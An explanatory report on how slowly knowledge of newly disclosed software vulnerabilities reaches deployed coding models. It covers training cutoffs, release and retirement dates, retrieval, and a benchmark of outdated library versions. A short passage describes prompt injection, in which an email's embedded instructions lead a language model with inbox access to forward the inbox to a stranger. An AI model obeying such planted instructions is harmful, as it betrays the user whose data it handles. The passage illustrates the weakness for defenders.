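# How quickly newly discovered security weaknesses reach deployed coding models

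## How news of a security flaw can reach a coding model

A coding model is a large language model that writes, completes or edits software from a plain-language description. Programmers use such models through tools like GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools or planned to. A model acquires most of its abilities during training on a very large collection of text and code. Its developer then releases it, and people may use it for a year or more.

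Researchers keep finding flaws in widely used libraries, maintainers publish repaired versions, and some functions that were once standard should no longer be used. Programmers learn of these changes from changelogs, automated warnings and colleagues. A coding model has this information only if somebody supplies it, and until then it can keep producing code that was acceptable when its developer collected the training data.

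### One flaw, from repair to dependency file

Requests is a Python library for fetching web pages and calling web services. It normally checks each server's TLS certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. A programmer can switch the check off with `verify=False`, for a test machine for example. In every version up to 2.31.0, the switch could stick:

```python
s = requests.Session()
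s.get("https://example.org/a", verify=False)
s.get("https://example.org/b")   # certificate still unchecked
```

The library kept the first connection open and reused it for the second call. An attacker able to intercept the traffic could then pose as the server.

This flaw first became public through its fix. In *Use TLS settings in selecting connection pool*, the contributor sigmavirus24 (2024) described the problem in a few lines and merged a fix into the library's code on 11 March 2024. For the next ten weeks the fix was public, but the flaw had no vulnerability number and no release included the fix.

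On 20 May 2024 the maintainers released version 2.32.0 and published a security advisory, a notice of which versions of a product are vulnerable and which are fixed. OSV's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024), the copy of that advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version before 2.32.0 as affected. GitHub assigned the flaw the number CVE-2024-35195 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue with one entry for each specific vulnerability in a specific product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign these numbers. A supplier without that authority can ask MITRE, the American research corporation that acts as assigner of last resort. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its own entry, *CVE-2024-35195 Detail*, an hour after the CVE record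 appeared.

OSV's *CVE-2024-35195* (2024) also links the flaw to CWE-670, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) entry for code whose control flow is always incorrect. CWE is a catalogue of general types of weakness. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness is an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, while a vulnerability is a specific instance of a weakness in one product. A single CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE entries.

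Ubuntu's developers added the fix to their own package on 21 May but removed it the next morning because it broke other software, including Docker's, according to their changelog on Launchpad (2024). By then the maintainers of Requests had withdrawn the release containing the fix. The *Requests* page on PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install packages, lists conflicts with the CVE mitigation as the reason. Version 2.32.2 followed on 21 May, and 2.32.3 soon after. A model that had learned the 20 May advice to "upgrade to 2.32.0" would have been recommending a withdrawn release two days later.

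The last step is the code that people write afterwards. A project usually lists its libraries in a dependency file, often pinned to an exact release such as `requests==2.31.0`. Automated update services reacted at once, and on 20 May a bot called Renovate was already proposing to change that line in other projects. Coding models were slower. In 2026, when the ten models that Wang and colleagues studied specified a version of Requests, it was still 2.31.0 three quarters of the time.

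### Four kinds of new knowledge

The Requests flaw is news about a release. The correction consists of a name and a number:

```
requests==2.31.0    # affected by CVE-2024-35195
requests>=2.32.2    # outside the affected range
```

The Python code that uses the library doesn't need to change. The three-line session above is vulnerable with 2.31.0 installed and safe with 2.32.2, so even a careful reading of the code wouldn't reveal the problem. A model can't work this out from general principles either. It must have been given this fact or be able to look it up.

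A different kind of news is that a way of writing code is unsafe. Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, use the example of YAML, a format for configuration files. The older loading function can build arbitrary Python objects, so a file from an attacker can run commands on the machine that reads it:

```python
settings = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)   # unsafe on untrusted text
settings = yaml.safe_load(text)
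```

Here the danger is visible in the line itself, and the lesson carries over to every program that reads a file from a stranger.

Occasionally a whole class of weakness is new. Programs that pass text to a language model created one, prompt injection, in which an outsider's text contains instructions that the language model then follows:

```python
prompt = "Summarise this email: " + email_text
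```

If a program uses a language model to process email and has access to the inbox, it may carry out an order in an email to forward the inbox to a stranger. The programmer has to restrict what the language model may do, because there is no `safe_` function to swap in. If a coding model's training data predates this kind of flaw, the data contains plenty of similar code but little that marks it as dangerous.

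The remaining kind of news is a deprecation: a maintainer's notice that programmers should stop using a function or package, though it may still work. The Requests flaw produced one of these too. Some projects replace the part of the library that opens connections, and in Requests' *2.32.2 (2024-05-21)* (2024), the release notes of that day, the maintainers deprecated the function on which those projects relied:

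```python
conn = self.get_connection(request.url, proxies)
conn = self.get_connection_with_tls_context(
    request, verify, proxies=proxies, cert=cert)
```

The accompanying code change, *Move _get_connection to get_connection_with_tls_context* (nateprewitt, 2024), offered a two-line bridge from the new function to the old one and urged maintainers to check whether their own version had the same flaw. A project that adds the bridge runs again but still has the flaw. In *APILOT*, Bai, Xuan and colleagues (2024) report that a deprecated function usually stays available for more than 100 days before it is removed, and calling it during that time raises no error. They also count functions that keep their name while a security fix changes their parameters or return values. These are hard for a model to handle because the outdated call still looks right.

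### Weights, context and knowledge cutoff

A model can hold news of a security flaw in its weights or in its context. The weights are numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model receives each time it is used: the programmer's request, the files the tool has opened, pages from a search, and any accompanying instructions. Knowledge in the weights is available on every request, but changing it takes further training or direct editing of the weights. Text in the context can be only minutes old, but it has to be supplied again for each request.

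The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data contains little or nothing. This date can be uncertain. Wang and colleagues found no official date for six of their ten models, so they asked the models themselves, which is weak evidence because a model can be wrong about its own training. A model's output also may not reflect everything published before its cutoff. Nine of the ten models had cutoffs later than May 2024, so the advisory for Requests could have been in their training data, but the old version number still dominated the output.

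### Four routes

The slowest route is through training data. When a developer trains a new model, it can include recent advisories, changelogs and repaired code. But an advisory is a single document, copied perhaps a few hundred times, while the old version number or function call appears in a vast number of existing projects. Bai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of developers do not update their packages regularly, which keeps old code in circulation for the next round of training as well. The developer can counter this by upweighting selected documents, which means repeating them, rephrasing them or sampling them more often. Only the model's developer controls this route. A library's maintainers can publish a clear advisory and hope that it is included in the training data.

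A developer can also alter the weights of a finished model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that train on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, and others that reward a model for secure output. Knowledge editing changes only a small part of the weights, so that the model gives a new answer on one matter, such as which function to call, and keeps its other behaviour. Only the developer of a closed model can alter its weights directly, and customers can do only what the developer's fine-tuning service allows. Anyone with the hardware can alter a model whose weights are free to download.

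Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. A program searches an outside source and places what it finds in the context before the model writes. Shi and Zhang's system, for example, starts from 704 known vulnerabilities with their fixes, groups them by CWE type and has a language model condense each group into guidelines. For each task, it has the model write a draft and explain what could go wrong, extracts the library calls from the draft, and uses all of this to find the closest guideline and a short piece of secure code. It then adds both to the request for the final version. Bai and colleagues' tool compiles a list of outdated functions from the change history of Python packages, checks the model's draft against the list, and asks again with any outdated functions it found banned. The builder of the coding tool usually controls this route, together with whoever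 maintains the source. Retrieval can't supply information about a new flaw until someone adds it to the source.

Standing instructions are text that accompanies every request to the model. The company behind a coding tool writes the system prompt, and a software team can add its own instructions in a project file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read when they start work. A team might add a line such as "Use Requests 2.32.2 or later" or "Load YAML only with `safe_load`". This route takes the least effort and gives the people who use the model the most direct control, and a new line takes effect on the next request. However, someone has to learn of the flaw and write the line, and a file that tried to list every vulnerable release of every library would soon take up context the model needs for the task.

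Some defences protect a project without giving the model new information. A scanner can reject `requests==2.31.0` before the code goes into use, but the model can still suggest the same line later. If the tool adds the scanner's warning to the context for a second attempt, the warning informs the model in much the same way as a retrieved page.

### Three tests of whether the knowledge has arrived

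Whether a fact has "reached" a model depends on how one checks. The easiest test is to ask the model for the fact, such as which versions of Requests CVE-2024-35195 affects, or whether it is safe to call `yaml.load` on an untrusted file. Asking a model to review existing code is a similar test, because the request directs its attention to security. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked models to review flawed programs that the models themselves had written, and the models recognised most of the flaws. However, the review included no sound programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

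Instructed use requires more of the model, which must apply the fact in code when instructed to. Requests range from the specific ("load the file with `safe_load`"), which supply the knowledge and test only whether the model complies, to the general ("follow good security practice"), which require the model to recall the relevant fact and recognize where it applies.

In unprompted use, the model applies the fact without anyone mentioning it. For example, a programmer asks for a script that reads a configuration file, and the script uses the safe function. This test is the closest to ordinary work, in which people ask for a feature and say nothing about security. *GoodVibe* (2026) aims for secure output without an explicit request. However, a model can pass by luck if it lists `requests` in a dependency file without a version, because the installer will normally fetch the newest release whether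 or not the model's training data included the flaw.

One of Patir and colleagues' cases shows how far apart statement and unprompted use can lie. The weakness is cross-site scripting, CWE-79, in which a web page displays a visitor's input as if it were part of the page's own code, so that an attacker can plant a working script. The standard defence is output encoding, which turns the special characters in the input into harmless text. In outline:

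```python
page = f"<p>Hello {name}</p>"                # unsafe
page = f"<p>Hello {html.escape(name)}</p>"   # encoded
```

Patir and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had already been fine-tuned for security. It scored around 95% on their questions about secure web programming, and they report that it could identify and explain output encoding. But when a programming task called for output encoding, the model put the visitor's input straight into the page. The program worked but was open to cross-site scripting. The 95% is an average over many principles, so the model may still have answered some questions about output encoding incorrectly. However, cross-site scripting was a textbook weakness decades before this model was trained, so neither its training cutoff nor a missing advisory can explain the failure.

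## Dates on record: from disclosure to a model that could know

The fix for the Requests flaw was public for ten weeks before the maintainers published an advisory, and after that the news still had to reach coding models. For it to reach them through training data, the developer has to collect new data and release a model trained on it, and people then have to start using that model. Developers publish many of the dates of these steps, so it is possible to estimate the shortest likely delay without testing any model.

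### Three waits

Let w be the wait from disclosure to the next data cutoff, r the time from that cutoff to the model's release, and s the time until a particular user switches to the new model. Then

```
delay = w + r + s
```

The first term depends on when the flaw happens to become public. Suppose that a developer's cutoffs come every c months and that a flaw becomes public x months after the latest one. It then waits c − x months for the next. If disclosures fall at random, every x between 0 and c is equally likely, and the average wait is

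```
(1/c) × ∫₀ᶜ (c − x) dx = c/2
```

The time from a flaw's publication to the next cutoff ranges from one day, if it is published the day before a cutoff, to almost c months, if it is published the day after. The average delay is c/2 + r + s.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models have had evenly spaced training data cutoffs. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the data for Sonnet 4.6 runs to August 2025. Sonnet 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Sonnet 5.5 has one of June 2026. The interval between cutoffs, c, is therefore five months, so a newly disclosed weakness waits an average of two and a half months for the next cutoff.

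Uneven spacing makes the average longer than half the typical interval, because more disclosures fall into the long intervals and those disclosures also wait longer. For intervals c₁, c₂ and so on, the average wait is

```
(c₁² + c₂² + ...) / (2 × (c₁ + c₂ + ...))
```

Anthropic's larger models had cutoffs in August 2025, January 2026, May 2026 and June 2026, at intervals of five, four and one months. The formula gives an average wait from disclosure to the next cutoff of 42/20, or 2.1 months, while half the average interval is 1.7 months. Both results assume that disclosures arrive evenly over the year. A burst just after a cutoff would raise the average wait.

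### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Anthropic publishes a specifications page for each model. The pages *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5* each list a cutoff and a release date. Claude Fable 5.2 is the newest and most capable model open to all users. Its release date comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its cutoff comes from *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a page in the software directory TrustList.

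OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. The model's rollout began on 3 September (Deutscher, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the successor's cutoff as 18 May.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Source of the cutoff | Release | Months from cutoff to release |
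|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | TrustList | 9 November 2026 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | TrustList | 17 November 2026 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | 28 September 2026 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 4.3 |

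Where the cutoff is given only as a month, the gap runs from the end of that month, so the true gap could be up to a month longer. The gaps range from two to six months and cover whatever the developer does between closing the data and releasing the model to customers, including most of the training and the safety tests.

A higher version number doesn't guarantee newer data. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, but the cutoff didn't change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the cutoff moved by 18 days. The c in the formula is therefore the interval between cutoffs, which can be much longer than the interval between releases. As of early December 2026, none of the six models has a cutoff late enough to include a flaw disclosed five months earlier, at the beginning of July.

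Anthropic distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which it considers the model well informed. The two fall in the same month for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. For Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, the training data runs to July 2025 but the reliable cutoff is February 2025. An advisory from April 2025 could therefore be in that model's data but fall in the period Anthropic considers less reliable.

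Outsiders can check such dates only roughly. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, tried to infer training timelines by asking models about dates and about themselves, and warned that all the results were estimates. Shankar also divides training into three stages: training on a huge general collection of text, then on selected high-quality material, then on how to behave as an assistant. A developer could stop collecting data for each stage at a different time, and a single cutoff date would not show this.

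### How long older models stay in use

Programmers can switch to a new model on the day it is released, but many programs request one exact model by name. These programs keep using the old model until someone edits the name or the model's developer withdraws the model.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each active model. For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, this date is exactly one year after release. Counting back one year from Sonnet 5's date puts its release at 30 June 2026, five months after its cutoff. Between August 2025 and June 2026, a programmer who used only Sonnet models had to wait about six and a half months, on average, for a model trained after a given disclosure. This included two and a half months until the next cutoff and about four more until that model's release.

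Fable 5.2 will stay in service until at least 9 November 2027, when its training data will be 16 months old. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) will offer an OpenAI model until at least 8 September 2027, also 16 months after its cutoff, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models can remain available beyond these minimum dates. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as active after an update on 23 November. Since Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, the model will remain available until at least late January 2027, almost 23 months after its reliable cutoff. A model with downloadable weights can stay in use for as long as somebody wants to run it.

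Coding tools can force users to switch models before the developer retires the old one. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its Copilot assistant would drop six models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic will keep available until at least 5 February 2027. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept access to one of the six, Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ends in August 2025.

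How much newer the data is after a forced switch depends on the replacement. GitHub suggested replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. On 1 September, Opus 4.7's data cutoff was seven months old and Opus 5's was three months old. Anthropic retired Haiku 3 on 20 April 2026 and recommended Haiku 4.5 as its replacement, whose reliable knowledge had ended almost 14 months earlier.

### React2Shell

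React is a JavaScript library for building web pages, and Vercel's Next.js is a popular framework based on it. In late November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson found a flaw that let outsiders run code on servers using certain React features. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, rates it 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Davidson reported the flaw privately to Meta, which created React, on 29 November. The React team and Vercel disclosed it and released a fix four days later.

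A working exploit was public about 30 hours later, as Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December. The next morning the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

The table lists those days alongside the dates for two Claude models. The release date of Opus 4.7 is again calculated as one year before its earliest retirement date.

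| Date | Event | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Davidson reports the flaw privately | −4 |
| 3 December 2025 | React and Vercel publish the flaw and the fix | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | A working exploit is public | 1 |
| 5 December 2025 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 2 |
| End of January 2026 | Training data for Opus 4.7 ends | 59 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | 134 |
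| 1 September 2026 | GitHub drops Opus 4.6 from Copilot | 272 |
| 5 February 2027 | Earliest date for Anthropic to retire Opus 4.6 | 429 |

For a Copilot user who stayed with Opus 4.6 until GitHub removed it, w was 59 days, r was 75 and s was 138. About half of the delay came after a model with newer data was released. A user who switched to that model on its release day would have waited 134 days. Opus 4.6 also shows that a model released after a disclosure may not have data about it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months after React2Shell became public, but its training data ended in August 2025.

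Even if a developer set a new cutoff every month and released each model one month later, a newly disclosed flaw would take six weeks on average to reach a released model, and users would still have to switch to it. Attackers had a working exploit for React2Shell within two days, so faster training would not close the gap. During the days when a flaw like this is most dangerous, the warning has to come from outside the model's weights, either through the context or from a tool that checks the finished code.

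The correction can also be made in project templates. Many web projects start as a copy of a standard template, and so do the applications that some tools build from a user's description. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's incident response team, told organisations to treat applications created from templates as potentially vulnerable. JFrog's *CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478 (“React2Shell”)* reports that default configurations were open to attack.

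A company that controls a template can change the version number in it on the day of the fix. Every new project then starts with the repaired release, even if the model's training data ended long before. But existing projects need a separate update, and a model that later rewrites the dependency file can put the old number back.

### Effective cutoffs and old copies

The calculations so far assume that everything published before a model's cutoff is available to the model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Dated Data*. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely.

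To estimate it, they took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version. The measure is perplexity. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )
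```

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better prediction gives a lower number. Text that a model has seen often in training tends to have a low perplexity.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexities and averaged the rest. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff. Sometimes several neighboring months have similarly low values, so they advise reading the cutoff as a range of dates.

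The method worked on models whose training data had a known date. The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity dropped noticeably around that month. Model size made little difference. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion weights had the same effective cutoff, although the smaller models' curves were more irregular.

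Other models best predicted text that was years older than their newest training data. RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers used at the time, is part of the cause. Each release of the archive has a date, but many of its pages are much older. A 2023 release contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, often on other websites that copied an article and never updated it. FalconRW, another of the models, was trained on data that excluded Wikipedia's own site. It still best predicted the versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because copies from other sites remained in the data.

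Duplicates make this worse. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their filters can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. People have had years to copy and lightly alter an old article, while the current version may appear in the data only once, so the model trains more on the old text.

A comparison between two versions of Pythia points to a remedy. The Pile, by design, includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Repeating the then-current version had kept the model aligned with it. This is an early case of data upweighting, although with encyclopedia articles rather than security advisories.

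Cheng and colleagues measured Wikipedia and newspaper articles, and the models they studied date from 2021 to 2024. Model developers may clean their data better now. The mechanism should apply to code at least as strongly, since programmers copy whole projects, including dependency files, and leave many of the copies unchanged.

For React2Shell, the January 2026 cutoff of Opus 4.7 is therefore a weaker assurance than it looks. The data could contain eight weeks of advisories and news about the flaw, but also years of projects that specify older versions of React. A cutoff date can't show that the model learned about the flaw, or that it will use a repaired version when somebody asks for a new web application. The data for Opus 4.6 ends in August 2025, so that model can't have learned about the flaw from it. The vulnerable version of Requests still appeared in the output of models whose cutoffs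 came after its advisory.

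## Which library versions models choose

A model may not choose the fixed version of a library even if its training data includes the security advisory. With their PinTrace benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured how often models choose Python library versions with known vulnerabilities. They gave 1,000 programming questions to ten models and checked the library versions in the answers against a vulnerability database. The models came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so all of them are older than the models now on sale.

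### The PinTrace tests

The questions come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Wang and colleagues selected questions from 2020 to 2025 whose accepted answer contained valid Python code and used at least one outside library. They kept only libraries with at least one known vulnerability, because no other library could produce a positive result. That left about 406,000 questions, from which they drew 1,000, giving less common libraries a better chance of inclusion. The sample covers 267 libraries. The data analysis libraries pandas and NumPy appear most often, followed by the web frameworks Django and Flask, and then Requests.

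Each model answered every question once in each of two formats. In one format it had to write a version in a comment beside each import:

```python
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

The prompts asked the models to give library versions, either in code comments or in a separate dependency file written with the code. In the dependency files, the models often listed only library names. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of its library references in comments but only 6% in dependency files. Across the ten models, the rates ranged from 27 to 95% in comments and from 6 to 59% in dependency files.

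About 11% of the version numbers in comments didn't match any published release. Most of these looked plausible. For example, several models wrote version 4.8.0 of the image library OpenCV, although its real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Wang and colleagues set the unmatched versions aside and looked up the CVEs known as of February 2026 for the rest.

When models wrote library versions in comments, the share of tasks that included at least one version with a known CVE ranged from 36.7% (Qwen3-30B) to 55.7% (Kimi-K2.5). Of the individual library references, 33 to 46% were to vulnerable versions. Between 63 and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a CVE rated high or critical. Of all recorded vulnerabilities in Python packages, 29% have such a rating.

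### How old the chosen versions are

The median version in the comments was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. The table shows the five models for which Wang and colleagues give enough detail to work out the dates. An asterisk marks a cutoff that they obtained by asking the model.

| Model | Median version dates from | Stated cutoff | Months before cutoff | Model released | Months before release |
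|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about April 2024 | August 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 23 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | July 2023 | April 2024* | 9 | January 2026 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | June 2023 | January 2026* | 31 | February 2026 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | March 2023 | December 2024* | 21 | July 2025 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B | May 2023 | December 2024* | 19 | July 2025 | 26 |

Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range depend on a model's self-reported training cutoff. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5 chose versions of almost the same age, and their lags differ mainly because their reported cutoffs are 21 months apart. Neither cutoff is very believable, since one falls 21 months before the model's release and the other only one month before, while recent Claude and GPT models have gaps of two to six months.

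Release dates are more reliable. When each of these five models came out, its median library version was 23 to 32 months old. Qwen3.5 came out seven months after the two Qwen3 models, but its median version was only one to three months newer than theirs.

Depending on the model, 72 to 91% of the CVEs in the versions it chose were already public before its cutoff. The lowest figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a published cutoff of January 2025. A lack of recent data could therefore explain at most about 28% of the CVEs for any model. These percentages count each CVE once per model, however often the model chose the affected version.

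### Why models prefer older releases

Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to the amount of text about each release. A version released years ago appears in many tutorials, forum answers and dependency files, while one released the month before the cutoff appears in few. When a model has to supply a version number, it tends to use the one that appears most often in its training data. Researchers have also had more time to find flaws in older releases, so the most common version is often a vulnerable one.

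This would explain why models from competing companies make the same choices. For example, Requests 2.31.0 dominated, although the library has more than 50 releases. For Django REST Framework, an add-on for building web services, 73% of the versions chosen were 3.14.0. The most common versions of NumPy and Django each had a 43% share.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also chose library versions that suited an earlier period of Python. Wang and colleagues installed the chosen libraries under several versions of Python and ran a type checker, which looks for calls that don't match the installed library. With DeepSeek-V3.2's choices, 91% of programs passed under Python 3.10 but only 34% under 3.12. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, removed a module that many older packages need during installation.

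However, nobody counted how often each version appears in the training data, so the explanation remains an inference. It agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for Wikipedia, where old copies outnumbered the current text. The questions may also have contributed. Three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and a model given code from 2020 has some reason to choose a library version from the same period. Training experiments can test the effect of frequency directly by controlling how often a fact appears in the training data.

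### Versions that the models did not write

When a model named a library without a version, Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release on PyPI as of February 2026. If that release had a known CVE, they counted it as a vulnerable choice by the model, which makes some of the study's figures hard to interpret.

The rule explains their report that all ten models specified `django==6.0.1`, 400 times in total, more often than any other vulnerable version that all ten shared. Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, but GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, and by their count GPT-5.4 never wrote a version newer than its cutoff. So the rule must have supplied the version number for GPT-5.4, and almost certainly did for most of the other models.

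The dates also show how the newest release could count as vulnerable. Django (2026) published version 6.0.2 on 3 February to fix six security issues in 6.0.1. The study's list of releases must therefore predate that fix, while its list of vulnerabilities includes the six flaws. The same applies to Flask 3.1.2, another of the five most frequent entries, which was the newest release until 3.1.3 fixed a flaw that became public on 19 February, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026). A programmer who installed Flask after the fix without specifying a version would normally have received the repaired release.

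The published totals put limits on how much the rule inflated the results, and for dependency files the effect is large. GPT-5.4 made 2,728 library references in that format and gave a version for about 176 of them, yet the study counts 427 vulnerable references. Even if all of those versions were vulnerable, the rule produced at least 251 of the 427, or 59%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the minimum is 54%. The reported exposure for dependency files, 22 to 44% of tasks, is therefore a poor measure of what these models chose.

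For versions in comments, the same arithmetic gives a minimum for the models' own choices:

```
vulnerable versions the model wrote
    ≥ vulnerable references − references without a version
```

Each reference without a version can account for at most one exposed task, so the same subtraction works for tasks. The table gives the results for the five models that rarely left out a version.

| Model | References without a version | Vulnerable references | Written by the model, at least | Exposed tasks, as reported | Exposed tasks, at least |
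|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | 827 | 712 (86%) | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 141 | 803 | 662 (82%) | 50.4% | 36.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 224 | 1,028 | 804 (78%) | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 197 | 855 | 658 (77%) | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 328 | 937 | 609 (65%) | 50.5% | 17.7% |

The true values would equal these minimums only if every release the rule filled in were vulnerable, which is very unlikely, so they are probably closer to the reported values. For GPT-5.4, the true exposure lies between 35 and 46% of tasks. The other five models left out 28 to 73% of versions, so their totals give almost no information about how many tasks their own choices exposed. The ages of the chosen versions and the share of Requests 2.31.0 are unaffected, because both are calculated only from versions that a model wrote.

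The mismatch in dates probably distorts another result. Wang and colleagues report that for 95% of the vulnerable versions, no release with the same major version number (the part before the first dot) was free of known CVEs. They conclude that small upgrades can't solve the problem. But Django released 5.2.11 and 4.2.28, with fixes for the older series, on the same day as 6.0.2. A project on Django 4.2.0 could install 4.2.28 and keep the same major version. A list of releases that ended before 3 February would not include 4.2.28.

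Wang and colleagues also write that OpenAI's support channel acknowledged the gap. They cite a thread on OpenAI's public developer forum. The opening post, *ChatGPT suggests library versions that are 12-24 months old and often have CVEs* by the user wa, lists four of the five most frequent vulnerable versions in PinTrace, including `django==6.0.1`. The post looks like the researchers' own disclosure rather than independent evidence. Someone who signed as "Mark G." replied that models had no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions and promised to pass the feedback to "the team".

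Mark G. may work for OpenAI, but the thread shows no staff role, and the reply is not an official confirmation. OpenAI directs support requests to a chat on its help site, and the ChatGPT team doesn't monitor the forum, according to an automated message to a user in another thread, *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?* Employees do sometimes reply on the forum. Gokul, for example, began an answer about a bug with "Gokul here from OpenAI".

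### Known flaws and exploitable programs

A program can use a library with a known CVE and still be safe, because many flaws matter only under certain conditions. One of the six flaws in Django 6.0.1 lets an attacker manipulate database queries, but only in programs that store map images in a PostGIS database and pass untrusted input to a specific setting. Another affects only sites that check passwords through a certain Apache web server module.

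The Flask flaw is even narrower. OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) rates it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker can exploit it only if the application sits behind a cache that stores pages meant for logged-in users, fails to mark those pages as private, and reads its session data in an unusual way. Yet the flaw affects every version up to 3.1.2, so a CVE count marks all of them as vulnerable, including the widely used 2.3.3. The flaw in Requests 2.31.0 matters only if a program turns off certificate checks and then reuses the connection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their count is an upper bound on exploitability.

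Many answers also failed before they could be deployed. With versions in comments, 20 to 63% of tasks passed both installation and the type checker. The most common failure was that the chosen versions would not install, often because two libraries required incompatible versions of a third.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the versions or the code caused the failures. They took failed answers that contained no known CVE, left the code unchanged and tried releases up to three steps away. This repaired the installation in 17 to 55% of cases, depending on the model, so a programmer who received one of these answers would often have had to change a version anyway, perhaps to a safer one.

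The more worrying answers passed every check but had a known CVE. They ranged from 7.6% of tasks for MiniMax-M2.5 to 26.3% for GPT-5.4, again including cases added by the latest-release rule. GPT-5.4 had the highest figure because far more of its answers worked.

### An instruction and a list of safe versions

Wang and colleagues then tested three changes to the prompt. The first added a sentence telling the model to avoid versions with known CVEs, the second added a list giving a safe version of each library, and the third added both the list and excerpts from each library's documentation. For the about 9% of libraries with no clean release, the list gave the version with the fewest known CVEs. The table shows the percentage of library references with a known CVE.

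| Model | Original prompt | Instruction | Safe versions | Safe versions and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.6 | 46.6 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 42.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 19.3 | 17.9 |
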